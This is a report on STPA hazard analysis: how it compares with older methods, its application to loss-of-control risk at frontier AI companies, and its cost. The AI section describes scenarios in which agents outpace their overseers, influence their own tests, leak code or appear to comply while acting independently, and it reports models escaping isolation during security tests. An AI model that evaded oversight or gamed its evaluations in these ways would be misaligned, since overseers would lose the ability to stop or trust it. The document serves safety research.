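The report isn't independent of the method's developers, since Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook. Van Houdt was one of the FAA's sponsors for the project. The report states that it doesn't represent FAA policy, and the participants gave their own views, not their agencies'. More than 80% of them had worked in aircraft certification and safety assessment, so it is still useful to know that they want their organisations to adopt STPA after trying it. But a survey like this can't establish how much more they found with STPA than with the older methods.

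Thomas and Van Houdt also summarise 60 uses and evaluations of STPA in aviation. None of the summaries mentions a hazard that an older method found and STPA missed. Perhaps there were no such hazards, but people also tend to give conference talks about methods that worked. Sulaman and colleagues looked for such hazards in a single system and found eight.

### Everything and more, or something different?

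STPA's developers interpret it as finding what the older methods find plus more causes, so a company could in principle replace the older methods with STPA. But each method may find some things the others miss, in which case a company should combine them.

STPA's developers have a good theoretical argument that it should find more than the older methods. STAMP counts component failures among the ways control can break down, so a complete STPA should include any failure that leads to a hazard. Fault trees and FMEA don't offer a similar guarantee for interactions between working parts. The spacecraft and Darlington studies are both consistent with this argument.

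A complete STPA is an ideal, however. Kim and Lundteigen, reliability researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, say STPA can "(theoretically)" provide a wider scope than other methods. In their outline of the process, they list HAZOP, FMECA and brainstorming alongside STPA as ways to find causes. This makes sense because an STPA analyst who draws "braking system" as a single box may overlook a valve inside it that an FMEA analyst would find on the parts list.

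The evidence fits the second reading better. In only one comparison is the second analyst known to have worked without seeing the first's results and were each method's findings checked against the other's. There, STPA missed 8 of the 21 hazards in the FMEA. The comparison covered one system with one analyst per method, so another pair of analysts might have produced a very different overlap. Even so, the result makes replacing FMEA risky, particularly for hardware. STPA still seems the better choice for a company that can use only one method and worries mainly about software and people.

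### Why counting hazards doesn't settle the question

An FMEA analyst counts failure modes, while an STPA analyst counts unsafe control actions, scenarios or requirements. The total also depends on how finely the analyst divides them. In the collision avoidance study, the STPA has separate entries for three missing signals: one to change gear, one to limit air and fuel, and one to switch off the engine. In all three cases, the engine's torque doesn't fall. Only the first has a match in the FMEA, so the other two count as found only by STPA. If the analyst had combined the three as "no signal to reduce torque", the count would have been two lower, but the analyst would have understood the car almost as well.

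Totals also depend on which losses the analyst includes. Kim and Lundteigen's STPA of an undersea gas compressor produced 129 unsafe control actions. Only 18 could lead to a gas leak that endangers people or the environment. Another 66 could damage the compressor, 36 could make it less efficient, and 9 could stop production needlessly. The owner may care about all of these, but comparing the total of 129 with the number of entries in a safety-only FMEA would be misleading.

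Even a fair count of findings doesn't show which ones matter. Suppose an STPA lists 100 possible causes of an accident and an FMEA lists 60. Over the next ten years, three causes lead to accidents. If the FMEA includes all three and the STPA only two, the shorter list was better, but nobody could have known this from the lists alone.

Researchers therefore need a record of what later went wrong, which is hard to get. A company that takes a warning seriously will fix the flaw, so the predicted accident never happens and the warning can look unnecessary. Companies also don't have to disclose when they have used STPA or what it found, as Thomas and Van Houdt point out. Nobody can compile a list of systems that passed an STPA and failed anyway, although such a list would be the most useful evidence of what the method misses.

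### Comparisons with a record of later failures

One way round this is to give the earlier design of a system that later had an accident to analysts who don't know what happened. Jamal and colleagues did this with the fertiliser plant, where an STPA team identified the causes of a fire that the original HAZOP had missed. Thomas and Van Houdt's survey of aviation work describes two more cases with some record of later events.

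The first case, published in 2014, applied STPA to an aircraft engine control system from Rolls-Royce that had already passed the standard safety assessment and two years of test flying. The analysis found a scenario in which a single common cause could lead to catastrophe, along with 30 other causes of unsafe behaviour, and several late design changes followed. Meanwhile, other aircraft were getting control systems with the same purpose that had been through the standard process but not STPA. Twice, such a system unexpectedly shut down both engines. Thomas and Van Houdt write that this happened "in exactly the way STPA predicted", and that the changes made after the second event matched those the earlier analysis had recommended.

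This is the most persuasive case in one respect, because the analysis came before the events and hindsight could not have shaped it. However, the shutdowns happened in similar systems, not the one the STPA had examined. Somebody had to judge how closely they matched the predictions, and the account comes from one of the method's developers.

The other case, which Thomas presented in 2020, had a fairer design than the fertiliser study because the older methods were applied afresh. Separate teams of professionals applied STPA, fault trees and FMEA to an automated cooling system without knowing about the incidents that had occurred after the real system went into operation. Only STPA identified the design flaws that led to those incidents. These flaws included unsafe automatic behaviour in certain conditions, wrong assumptions about the operators and flawed procedures.

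All of these cases favour STPA, and together they make it hard to dismiss its extra findings as padding. But the sample is small and may be unrepresentative. Researchers tend to choose puzzling accidents, which are often puzzling because the usual methods failed to predict them. STPA will do well if every test case involves working components and confused operators. FMEA might do better on accidents caused by a worn bearing or a cracked pipe, but these are less interesting to study.

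A better trial would draw accidents at random from an industry's records before anyone checked which method had missed them. Several teams would use each method, and independent judges would decide which teams' lists included the cause of each accident. The judges would also count the warnings that were not followed by an accident.

### What this means for AI systems

None of these comparisons was designed to test the methods on a machine-learning model. Of the AI analyses described earlier, the closest is the 2023 study of text-to-image models by Rismani, Delos Santos and Moon, in which FMEA and STPA drew attention to different problems. But the same lead author did both analyses, so ideas from one could easily have influenced the other. The researchers also had no record of later harm to check the results against, so the study can't show which method works better.

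The results from brakes and engines may apply to AI products to some extent. Many of the problems that STPA found in those systems involved software that worked as designed and people who misunderstood it, and both are common in AI products. FMEA also loses one of its usual advantages with an AI product, because a trained model has no list of parts with known ways of failing. But an FMEA analyst can still go through the steps of building the model, as in the text-to-image study.

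Researchers could run a proper trial on AI products with known incidents by giving the pre-launch design documents to separate teams, each using a different method, and comparing each team's list of hazards with what happened later. Scoring would need some care, because any competent team would write down that a sepsis model will sometimes miss a sick infant, whichever method it used. A harder test is whether the team foresaw that staff would treat the absence of an alert as a sign that the infant was well.

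## What has STPA shown about risks at frontier AI companies?

Analysts have used STPA to describe several plausible ways a frontier AI company could lose control of the AI its own staff use. Most involve slow decisions, missing information or unclear responsibility rather than a broken safeguard. But the three main studies rely on public documents or invented scenarios, so they can't show how often any of this happens.

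The broadest of the three is *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, which Aurelio Carlucci of the University of Oxford and three colleagues presented at a machine learning workshop in 2026. They applied STPA and two related methods to a company whose engineers use an AI coding agent, a program that can write code and run commands for hours with little supervision.

### A company that uses its own AI

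Carlucci and colleagues define "loss of control" as a state in which people in the company can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop the changes that AI makes to the company's code and systems in time to prevent serious harm. This doesn't require a sudden escape, and an ordinary software bug counts only if it contributes to that state. They chose to study companies' internal use of AI because a company may let an agent change company code, and possibly the software that trains and tests its models.

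The team based the generic company on documents by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, laws in California and the European Union, and research on supervising potentially untrustworthy AI. They gave it reasonable safeguards. Staff monitor the agent, review its code, restrict its access to sensitive files and can report concerns. The team wanted to know whether serious risks remained despite these safeguards.

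Carlucci and colleagues listed six losses: loss of intellectual property, adherence to the company's own ethical and safety policies, reputation, revenue, legal compliance, and human control over the company's code and infrastructure. None is a death or an injury. They explain that the stakeholders are the developer and its executives, and that harm to the public belongs to a larger system that includes the company. This keeps the analysis manageable, but it also affects which hazards are included, because each must lead to a listed loss. An analyst who started from the public's losses might have added a hazard such as "the company knows of a danger and no outside authority does".

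These are the eight hazards, slightly reworded:

- H-1: The AI has more permissions than its task requires
- H-2: Staff put the AI's output into use without an effective independent check
- H-3: People see critical monitoring data only after automated tools have filtered it
- H-4: Safeguards don't match what the model can do
- H-5: The AI works on a problem beyond what anyone has validated it for
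- H-6: The AI acts faster than its overseers can notice and intervene
- H-7: The AI influences the tests, monitoring tools or training data that the company uses to judge it
- H-8: Other systems depend on the AI in ways that prevent a safe shutdown or a return to an earlier state

Each hazard has the two usual constraints, one to prevent it and one to end it, and the team added a third for recovering from any losses. For H-6, the first constraint is that overseers must be able to detect and stop a dangerous action before the AI completes it. If they can't, the company must slow the AI down or hold back its output until they catch up. If losses have occurred, the company must stop the AI, check everything it did during that period, and redesign the system before starting it again.

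### A stop order that arrives too late

The control structure has three controllers: a safety team at the top, then a software engineer, then the agent, which acts on the company's code. Together they have seven control actions, such as stopping the agent, changing its permissions and writing code. The analysts asked STPA's four questions about each action and recorded 22 unsafe control actions.

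The one they discuss most is that the safety team stops the agent only after it has produced harmful output. The order is correct and the agent obeys it, but the harm has already happened. Their tables trace this to four general causes:

- **Slow procedure.** The safety team knows it should stop the agent, but the company's decision process takes too long.
- **Delayed feedback.** A warning exists but waits in a queue or gets lost on the way to the team.
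- **Too much feedback.** The warning arrives among so many routine reports that nobody notices it.
- **Earlier spread.** Other automated systems have already picked up the harmful output, so stopping the agent doesn't undo the damage.

Quicker decisions may not be enough. In a hypothetical case, a warning takes 30 minutes to reach the safety team and a manager takes another 20 minutes to approve a shutdown, but a harmful change to the code goes live after 10 minutes. The order comes 40 minutes too late, and would still come 30 minutes too late if the manager took half as long. The company could solve the problem by making the change wait for a check, as the second constraint for H-6 requires.

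OpenAI has since described a faster way to stop its models, a central system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order (*Managing frontier AI risk*, November 2026). This is useful, but the first three causes on the list concern the time before anyone gives that order, and the fourth concerns damage that the order can't reverse. A company checking for this problem would also have to measure the time between the first warning and the order.

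The list of unsafe control actions also includes the opposite mistake, stopping an agent that is working normally. This can be hazardous as well as unproductive. In one scenario in the analysis, a false alarm makes staff trust the safety team less, so they are slower to obey a justified order later. Clinicians on the sepsis ward dismissed a correct alert for the same reason. Another entry links the agent's failure to write code, when an engineer has given it a valid task, to H-4, a mismatch between the safeguards and the model, but it is hard to see how one leads to the other.

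### Reasons to hesitate

A safety team might also be slow to act because the company doesn't want it to act. Simon Mylius identified this possibility in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which concerns a research agent that might leak a company's confidential code. Mylius started with 18 hazards and followed four unsafe control actions, chosen for variety rather than importance, through to loss scenarios.

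In one scenario, security staff detect an attempted leak but delay the shutdown because the company is under commercial pressure to finish urgent research, and they convince themselves that closer monitoring will be enough. They also lack the authority to enforce a shutdown when research leaders resist. The company would have to decide in advance who can stop the work and make sure that research managers can't overrule them. Better detection would not help, because the staff already know about the attempt.

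Mylius compared the results with an earlier outline of a safety argument for the same scenario and found several causes the outline had not mentioned. This is a weak test, since the outline was not meant to be exhaustive. Mylius also accepts that another systematic method might have found the same causes.

Carlucci and colleagues list a similar cause, in which a controller knows the safe action but would face bad personal or organisational consequences for taking it. They link it to an engineer who stops the agent too late and to a safety team that never stops it, but not to a safety team that stops it too late. Mylius had described that combination a year earlier, so even a long, orderly table can omit a fairly obvious entry.

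Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems*, tried to make such omissions less likely. Their paper, which they revised in 2026, provides a table of ways in which people could lose control of a system that contains AI. Analysts are meant to use it as a set of prompts when they write loss scenarios. These are some of its entries, grouped by where in the control loop the trouble lies:

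| Part of the loop | Possible causes of lost control |
|---|---|
| How people decide what to do | Regulators have set no adequate limits; people relax the limits after a quiet period; people decide too slowly |
| What people believe about the AI | They underestimate or overestimate its abilities; conditions have changed since they tested it |
| The system that contains the AI | The AI has goals its designers didn't intend, or gives the intended goals the wrong priority |
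| Commands and feedback | Messages arrive late, incomplete or wrong |

Dependence is the most relevant entry for a company. People may know that they should take an AI system offline but refuse because revenue, an essential service or their own reputation depends on it. This is broader than the commercial pressure Mylius describes, and could apply to a hospital or a government as well as an AI company. Barrett and colleagues also consider AI systems that work much faster than the people overseeing them. The overseers can't wait to see what such a system does and then react, so they have to predict its behaviour, and they will probably predict it badly.

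Overestimating an AI system can be dangerous too. A company might give an agent a job beyond its abilities and then rely on the result. This can cause harm even if the agent has no hidden goals or unexpected capabilities.

The table covers only the simplest case, in which people oversee one system that contains AI and is already in operation. Barrett and colleagues left out groups of AI agents and AI that changes its own training. They also left out managers and regulators, except to note that both influence the limits the overseers apply. This omission is significant because being able to include managers and regulators is one of the main reasons to use STPA.

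Barrett and colleagues' only worked example is an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI to look for bomb threats in chat messages. In one scenario, the staff who check samples of the AI's work miscalculate its error rate and then adjust the AI in the wrong direction. In another, they add a single term to its instructions and unexpectedly make it less accurate overall. Barrett and colleagues found the table straightforward to use and many of its rows relevant. But they had written the table themselves and didn't compare the results with an STPA done without it.

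### Duties with no named owner

Carlucci and colleagues' STPA also excludes executives, the board and regulators, because its highest controller is the safety team. The researchers examined senior management with a companion method called STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), which Fleming introduced in a 2015 MIT thesis.

STECA is meant for systems that exist only as a plan. Analysts take a written description of how the system should work and check whether each control loop is complete, whether someone is responsible for each safety task, and whether the controllers coordinate. AI companies don't publish such a description in one place, so the team wrote one from safety frameworks, risk reports and laws. When the team couldn't tell from these sources who performed a task, it recorded a gap instead of guessing.

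They found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The public documents were fairly detailed about technical safeguards, where most of the questions were about speed and capacity, such as whether human reviewers could keep up with the volume of code. They were much vaguer about who sets policy. Four control actions had no named person or team to carry them out:

- Maintaining the policy on which sensitive resources the AI can use
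- Assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and preparing the quarterly summaries that California law requires
- Pausing or restricting a model when the company loses confidence in it
- Reporting safety incidents to the regulator

California gives companies 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat. A company that first has to work out who is responsible for reporting could easily miss the shorter deadline.

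The team found a related gap in four of the technical safeguards, whose documentation didn't identify who wrote and updated the rules behind them. Reviewers examine each code change separately, so nobody is explicitly responsible for checking whether hundreds of acceptable changes have weakened the company's overall protection.

They also report that the documents let a senior safety officer authorise temporary internal use of a model before a full audit is complete, but give nobody a matching power to reduce its use. This seems a little overstated, because according to one of their own tables, the same officer can "restrict" the scope of deployment as part of decisions about scaling. The better-supported finding is that the documents name no one who can pause a model that staff are already using.

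Carlucci and colleagues stress that a task without a named owner in public documents may have one inside the company. Their findings are best read as questions for a company, which could answer most of them in a sentence. Until it does, an outside auditor can't tell whether anyone is doing the task.

Naming the people involved doesn't guarantee that they have enough power. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, one of the documents the team used, has an internal Safety Advisory Group recommend safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees these decisions. By the handbook's definitions, the group gives feedback and the leadership holds the control action. An analyst would therefore ask what happens if the leadership rejects a correct recommendation, and whether the board would find out in time.

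### Safeguards that weaken together

The third method in Carlucci and colleagues' study was FRAM, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method. Erik Hollnagel developed it to study how everyday work varies, including when nothing has gone wrong. Analysts describe each activity by its inputs, outputs, preconditions, resources, controls and timing, then link its outputs to the activities they affect. They look for problems that arise when several activities vary at once, even though each stays within acceptable limits.

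The team modelled six activities, such as writing code with the agent, approving its changes and setting company policy. Their main finding was that safeguards could gradually weaken together. For example, a manager might grant an exception so that a project can finish, someone might remove an alert rule that has never caught anything, and the agent might produce more code each month while the number of reviewers stays the same. Each decision is reasonable, but the same pressures push all of them towards less protection: the wish to work faster, tiredness with false alarms and growing trust in the agent.

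Drift in several checks at once can greatly increase the number of problems a company misses. Suppose a company has three independent checks and each misses 10% of serious problems. Only 0.1% of problems get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If each check drifts until it misses 30%, then 2.7% get through, which is 27 times as many. Even more will get through if the checks tend to miss the same problems.

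FRAM produced three other patterns:

- **Sudden mismatch.** The company switches to a new model overnight, while its monitoring is still set up for the old one.
- **A shifting standard.** The agent writes more and more of the company's code, tests and documentation, which then become the standard for judging its later work. Any consistent bias becomes part of the tests that should reveal it.
- **Anchored review.** A reviewer reads the agent's explanation before or alongside its code. Even a careful reviewer may then check whether the code fits the explanation instead of judging it independently.

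The team also discarded two patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the company's safeguards and the other because it was ordinary software quality management. Their willingness to drop results is reassuring, because a method that turns every possibility into a finding would be of little use.

STPA can find at least some drift. Carlucci and colleagues' STPA includes a controller who stops reacting to warnings after many harmless ones. Barrett and colleagues, working from the same theory, discuss how controls decay as organisations become complacent, which Leveson's study of Walkerton also showed. FRAM's contribution here was to show several safeguards weakening together for a shared reason.

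STPA analysts are less likely to notice this drift because they examine one control action at a time. The diagram also limited the analysis, because none of its seven control actions sets an alert threshold or a review rule, so the four questions did not cover a manager who loosens one. A larger diagram would probably have revealed some of the drift, but someone would still have had to compare the rows and notice that they all described changes in the same direction.

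The two kinds of finding require different evidence from companies. A good description of the organisation can show whether someone has the authority to stop a model, but not whether reviews have become less careful since last year. Carlucci and colleagues therefore suggest that companies regularly report figures such as the number and age of exceptions, the time between an alert and a response, and the amount of AI-written code compared with reviewers' capacity. They recommend publishing summaries and giving the full data to an auditor in confidence, because some of these figures could help an attacker.

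### How strong is the evidence?

Carlucci and colleagues say they have not confirmed that any of these hazards occurs in practice, and they do not rank the hazards because they have no data on frequency or consequences. They had worried that public documents would contain too little for a useful analysis, but they found enough to build a plausible control structure. However, companies write such documents to describe how work should happen. FRAM in particular depends on observing what people actually do, which the team couldn't do.

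They also argue that tests of the model alone would not have revealed their findings. This is true but unsurprising, because such tests don't measure things like how quickly a manager approves a shutdown. None of the three studies made the more informative comparison, which is with the risks a few experienced engineers and managers could list in an afternoon without STPA. That group would probably mention slow approvals and commercial pressure, but might not think of the lack of authority to pause a model, or of safeguards weakening together.

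Carlucci and colleagues did not try the older methods either, so their study provides no evidence that STPA found more than an FMEA of the same company would have. They rejected fault trees and FMEA partly because these methods trace accidents to the failure of individual parts. But the fault trees for air traffic control showed that analysts can include a person's mistaken belief if they think of it.

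All three studies describe people who fail to act in time, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Sean Fillingham co-wrote two of the studies, and both of those teams thank Mylius for advice. All three studies also used the same theory, which directs analysts to look for late control actions.

A more basic problem is that an advanced model might act strategically. Carlucci and colleagues raise this as a limit of FRAM, which assumes that people and machines do their best under imperfect conditions. STPA handles this somewhat better, since misleading feedback is one of the standard causes that analysts look for. For example, Barrett and colleagues' table has an entry for an AI system that appears to comply while acting independently.

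When a controller has the wrong process model, analysts usually recommend better feedback. This works on the sepsis ward because an infant doesn't change its symptoms to mislead a monitor. But a strategic AI model might change its behaviour in response to new monitoring, so analysts would have to check whether each remedy creates new scenarios, and STPA's four steps give no rule for when to stop checking.

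Barrett and colleagues find some hope in the fact that STPA has already been used on large organisations, where one chief executive controls thousands of people who collectively know far more. They admit that AI may differ in its speed and in how widely it could deceive, and they leave open whether STPA would work for AI much more capable than people. They argue that even if such a system were uncontrollable, trying to draw its control structure could help by showing designers that they should not build it.

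OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that during internal security tests, OpenAI's models got past controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at OpenAI and at another company, Hugging Face. This happened in July 2026, shortly after Carlucci and colleagues' paper appeared. It shows that a frontier company can lose control of a model it is using internally, which supports the general concern in the three studies but doesn't confirm their particular scenarios.

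### What companies say about finding hazards

In 2025, Mylius reviewed the safety frameworks of frontier AI companies. Some described workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but none described a systematic method for identifying hazards, even though international risk management guidelines say that organisations should identify risks systematically.

That review is now out of date. Anthropic issued a new version of its framework in February 2026, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules in August. Mylius's finding may still hold for some companies, but it isn't safe to assume it holds for all of them.

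OpenAI's recent publications mostly emphasize safeguards. In May, OpenAI (2026) released a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new laws, and says that it draws on standards such as ISO 42001, which covers AI management. The main headings of its November publication cover ways of dealing with hazards: containing models during research, testing and monitoring them in internal use, preventing misuse after release, and responding to incidents. A company could use STPA or another structured method to decide which safeguards it needs, but the headings don't mention one.

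OpenAI has also begun to promote safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes these as organised, defensible arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls them an "aspirational north star" and says the company is still working on a framework for them. Its early guidelines are grouped into technical safeguards, operational guidelines and investigations of misalignment incidents.

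A safety case needs a list of hazards, because a company can't argue that it has prevented a hazard it never identified. Mylius shows how an STPA could supply the list. The main claim, that the system is safe for a stated use, rests on claims that the company has prevented each loss. Those rest on claims about hazards, then unsafe control actions, then loss scenarios, and finally on evidence that the safeguards work. On the sepsis ward, an engineer could disconnect a monitor and record that the display showed a warning. That record would support the claim that a missing measurement won't reassure a clinician, which in turn supports the claim that the system is safe to use.

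When the system changes, staff can follow these links to see which parts of the argument they need to revise. Mylius also thinks the structure can give people confidence that they haven't missed any causes, but that confidence is justified only to the extent that the STPA was complete. If the analysts left the research leadership out of their diagram, it will be missing from the safety case too, and the argument may look just as thorough.

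Outside assessments may not encourage AI companies to look for organisational hazards. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because the company tested its models more broadly and worked with a range of external testers. Such tests are valuable, but they mostly examine what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has published a report on safeguards that explicitly leaves out risk governance and safety culture. One report can reasonably have a narrow scope, but the three STPA studies found most of the problems they identified in those two areas.

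Mylius recommends that each company name its hazard analysis method in its safety framework. Outsiders could then judge how carefully the company had searched for risks before choosing its safeguards, and the company wouldn't have to reveal details that could help an attacker.

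## How much time and expertise does an STPA take?

A small team can spend a day or two on STPA and find flaws worth knowing about, but a thorough analysis of a large system can take months. Published figures mostly count the analysts' hours and rarely include training, the time colleagues spend answering questions, or the work of keeping the analysis up to date.

### From 20 control actions to 360 scenarios

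In an invented hospital system with 20 control actions, the analyst asks four questions about each one, which gives 80 cells to fill in. Some cells stay empty and others hold several unsafe control actions, as one cell for the blood test did. If the average is 1.5 per cell, the analyst ends up with 120. With three loss scenarios for each unsafe control action, there are 360 scenarios to write. At 20 minutes per scenario, that step alone takes 120 hours, or three working weeks.

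These totals are plausible. The STPA of the undersea gas compressor produced 129 unsafe control actions, and Crombie and Byrne's STPA produced 155 loss scenarios. At the invented rates, each additional control action adds 18 scenarios and six hours of work.

### Listing every combination of conditions

The four questions leave the analyst to think of the circumstances, such as the infant's anaemia. Thomas proposed a stricter procedure in the same dissertation in which he criticized fault trees. The analyst chooses the conditions that matter for a control action, lists every combination in a "context table", and decides for each row whether the action would be hazardous.

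The simplest example is a computer that opens a train's doors. Whether leaving them shut is hazardous depends on four yes-or-no conditions: whether the train is moving, whether it is at a platform, whether there is an emergency, and whether someone is in the doorway. These conditions can combine in 16 ways.

Thomas also analyses a valve that shuts off the steam line in a nuclear power plant. There are again four conditions: three possible leaks and whether the backup cooling is adequate. For each of the 16 combinations, the analyst has to judge closing the valve, closing it too early, closing it too late and leaving it open. Thomas condenses these 64 judgements about one command into six unsafe control actions.

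If the hospital's analyst did the same for all 20 control actions, the work would grow like this:

| Yes-or-no conditions for each control action | Combinations | Judgements for 20 control actions |
|---|---|---|
| None listed, only the four questions | – | 80 |
| 4 | 16 | 1,280 |
| 6 | 64 | 5,120 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 81,920 |

Every extra condition doubles the number of judgements. Long tables are also hard to check. In Thomas's table for leaving the valve open, one row repeats the conditions of another, so the case with no leak and inadequate backup cooling is missing. This is evidently a typo, and the surrounding text suggests that Thomas had considered the missing case. But the table has only 16 rows, and an analyst with 5,120 judgements to check would probably miss more.

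Thomas calls the full procedure a "brute-force" approach and suggests several shortcuts. Train doors should stay shut while the train is moving, whatever the other conditions are, so one row of the table can replace eight. A single "emergency" column can stand for fire, smoke and toxic gas. Analysts can also write rules. For a reactor, the rule "closing the valve while backup cooling is inadequate risks overheating the reactor" fills in half of the table. Software can expand a short table into a detailed one. The expanded train door table has ten columns of sensor readings, and Thomas says it would be unreasonable to ask engineers to read it.

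The shortcuts save time but require someone who knows the system. For example, an analyst without that knowledge might list a door's states as "open" and "closed" and miss that it can also be partly open.

The extra work has benefits. Early versions of STPA didn't cover control actions that went on for too long. Thomas's procedure found hazards of this kind that earlier analyses had missed, and the category became part of the method in 2011. The tables also expose conflicts, such as whether to open a moving train's doors when there is a fire on board. But they cover only the conditions that somebody has included as columns. Without a column for earlier antibiotics, even a complete table for the blood test would miss the spoiled sample.

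The usual four steps don't require context tables. The tables make most sense for a few critical commands with well-understood conditions, like those for the valve. An AI coding agent's instructions can vary in so many ways that nobody could list all the combinations.

### Learning the method

Thomas (2024) tells newcomers in *STPA Introduction* that they need training and practice with a qualified instructor to become proficient. Google uses STPA to prevent outages in its software. In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus describes several attempts to train the company's engineers in the method.

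The first class, in 2021, had 40 people. Examples such as the Mars Polar Lander interested them, but they didn't see how these applied to software with no physical parts. The trainers then tried a two-day workshop on control structures alone. The participants made a solid start, but two days was too short to teach them how much detail to put in a diagram. Seven people had also brought seven unrelated systems, and the trainers struggled to learn enough about each one to give useful advice.

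A later three-day workshop covered all four steps. It filled up within a few days, but only about half of the registrants came. Most attendees enjoyed it but didn't try STPA on their own systems afterward. Google responded with shorter tutorials and began recording lessons with homework, so that engineers could start an analysis as they learned.

Holthaus strongly favors STPA and thinks companies need to use it, so there is little reason to doubt these disappointing results. They also show why the length of a course understates the staff time needed to train an analyst. If 20 engineers attend a three-day workshop and two of them go on to do an analysis, the company has used 30 days of staff time for each new analyst.

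Google has had specialists guide its teams. USENIX's *STPA for Software Systems* includes the biography of a Google engineer who has applied STPA and related methods for five years. A company starting now would have to hire someone with similar experience or wait for its own staff to gain it.

### Learning the system

Analysts also need time with the people who know how the system works. In 2021, a Google program that trims unused computing quotas received a usage figure that was far too low for an important service. It scheduled a cut several weeks ahead so that someone could object, but nobody received a warning, and the cut caused a major outage. In a December 2024 article for USENIX, a computing association, Google's Tim Falzone and Ben Treynor Sloss explain that engineers had paid close attention to the rule for adjusting quotas but understood less well the calculation of current use,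 which combined several data sources in a complicated way. An analyst would have needed help from someone who understood that calculation, and that person usually has other work to do.

The diagram can be small. Holthaus reports that a typical control structure at Google has 10 to 15 boxes, and that one team noticed missing feedback as soon as it had drawn a structure with only four. Most of the work is agreeing on what the boxes do. In Google's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, Snover says that engineers often fall silent when someone asks them what their system's goal is.

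After the analysis, somebody has to read the results and decide what to do about them. A manager who spends five minutes on each of the 360 invented scenarios needs 30 hours, not counting the time to fix anything. This review time may be the hardest to reduce, because a more thorough analysis takes longer to review.

### Starting again with each new model

An STPA describes a system at one point in time. An aircraft may keep the same braking system for decades, so its maker can use one analysis for many years. AI companies often replace a model within months, and each replacement could make part of an existing analysis wrong.

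How much the analysts have to redo depends on what has changed. If the developers of the sepsis model retrain it to catch more cases but it also raises more false alarms, the control structure and the scenario about the unlinked monitor stay the same. The analysts have to review the scenario about clinicians who ignore alerts, because clinicians will now see more false ones. If the new version also recommends a dose of antibiotics, the analysts have to add to the diagram and may have to identify new hazards.

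*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* argues that a company can reuse much of an STPA from one product or threat to the next, and that the diagram shows which control actions a change affects. Thomas recommends recording how each detailed condition relates to a hazard, so that analysts can update only the relevant parts.

The saving could be large. If the invented hospital system had four new models a year and the analysts had to redo a quarter of the scenarios for each, the updates would take 120 hours a year, as long as writing all the scenarios the first time. Redoing all the scenarios for each model would take 480 hours a year.

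Reusing an earlier analysis is harder with a general-purpose model because its developers don't fully know what has changed. An engineer who replaces a valve can look up which control actions depend on it, but a company that replaces the model behind its coding agent may discover only later that the new one can work unsupervised for much longer. The control structure diagram would stay the same, but the unsafe control action "engineer stops the agent too late" would have new causes. The analysts therefore have to test the new model before they can tell which scenarios to revise, and some of its abilities may show up only in use.

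A company may skip updating its STPA when a release is urgent. An outdated STPA could be worse than none if managers take it as evidence that someone has checked the current model.

### What projects have recorded

A few projects have published figures for their effort:

| Analysis | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google's pilot | Two engineers, part-time for five months | Defects linked to at least four major incidents |
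| Road closures on Google Maps | 27 hours across five engineers, including fixes | Seven design flaws |
| A staff training programme at Google | Three people, about 50 hours over four months | Too little support from leaders and for local representatives |
| US missile defence | Two people, three months | Flaws that took six months to fix |

The figures for the pilot, the best-known case, come from *STPA at Google*, a 2021 report by Falzone and Thomas that Mylius quotes. According to the quotation, an STPA done in advance "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That judgement was made after the incidents, and Thomas helped develop the method. "Part-time" is also vague. Two engineers working half time would have spent five person-months on the pilot, but only two at one day a week. Neither figure includes the time of the colleagues they consulted.

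The road closure case is more informative because the engineers counted their hours. The planned software would compare each new file of closures with the previous one and add any differences to the map. Reviewers had approved this simple design. Klein then asked the developers for an hour and a half to try STPA, and they found three problems. In one, the software fails to add a closure to the map. The next file contains the same closure, so the software finds no difference and never retries, and Google Maps directs drivers onto a road that is closed, for example, for a parade.

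The developers asked for more sessions and eventually found seven flaws, each taking about four hours to find. Nobody had built the software yet, so they could fix the flaws by rewriting the design document. Google's engineers had analysed only about 20% of the control structure by then. At the same rate, the whole structure would have taken 135 hours, although later sections might have contained fewer flaws.

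Klein says that Google's engineers "rarely have the time to complete an STPA", usually because they find so much in the first fifth of the analysis. Falzone and Treynor Sloss put the effort at "engineer-weeks of work per analysis" and report hundreds of scenarios across some of Google's most complex systems. They don't say how many of the analyses were complete.

The training programme was a much smaller system. In *STPA for program management*, Ram and Holthaus (2025) analysed how a team at Google chose courses on generative AI for the company's staff. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week. The diagram had only a few boxes, and Ram and Holthaus describe the result in their slides as accurate but "not exhaustive". They recommended stronger backing from leaders and better support for the representatives in each division, changes that an experienced manager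 might have suggested after a few conversations.

The STPA of a missile defence system is usually said to have taken two people three months, or six person-months if they did nothing else. That is little work for a weapons system, and the six months of fixes that followed probably cost far more. A company that budgets only for the analysis will be unprepared for the cost of the fixes.

All these accounts come from people who were pleased with the method. Holthaus's account of the workshop participants who never began an analysis is the closest of these to a record of failure, but Holthaus doesn't explain whether they lacked time, confidence or interest.

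The figures also don't show that STPA takes much longer than the alternatives. The students who tried three methods took only somewhat longer with STPA than with FMEA, and Rismani and colleagues spent about the same time on each. For a small system, the difference in hours may be modest, and the main extra difficulty is finding someone who knows how to do an STPA.

### Starting with something simpler

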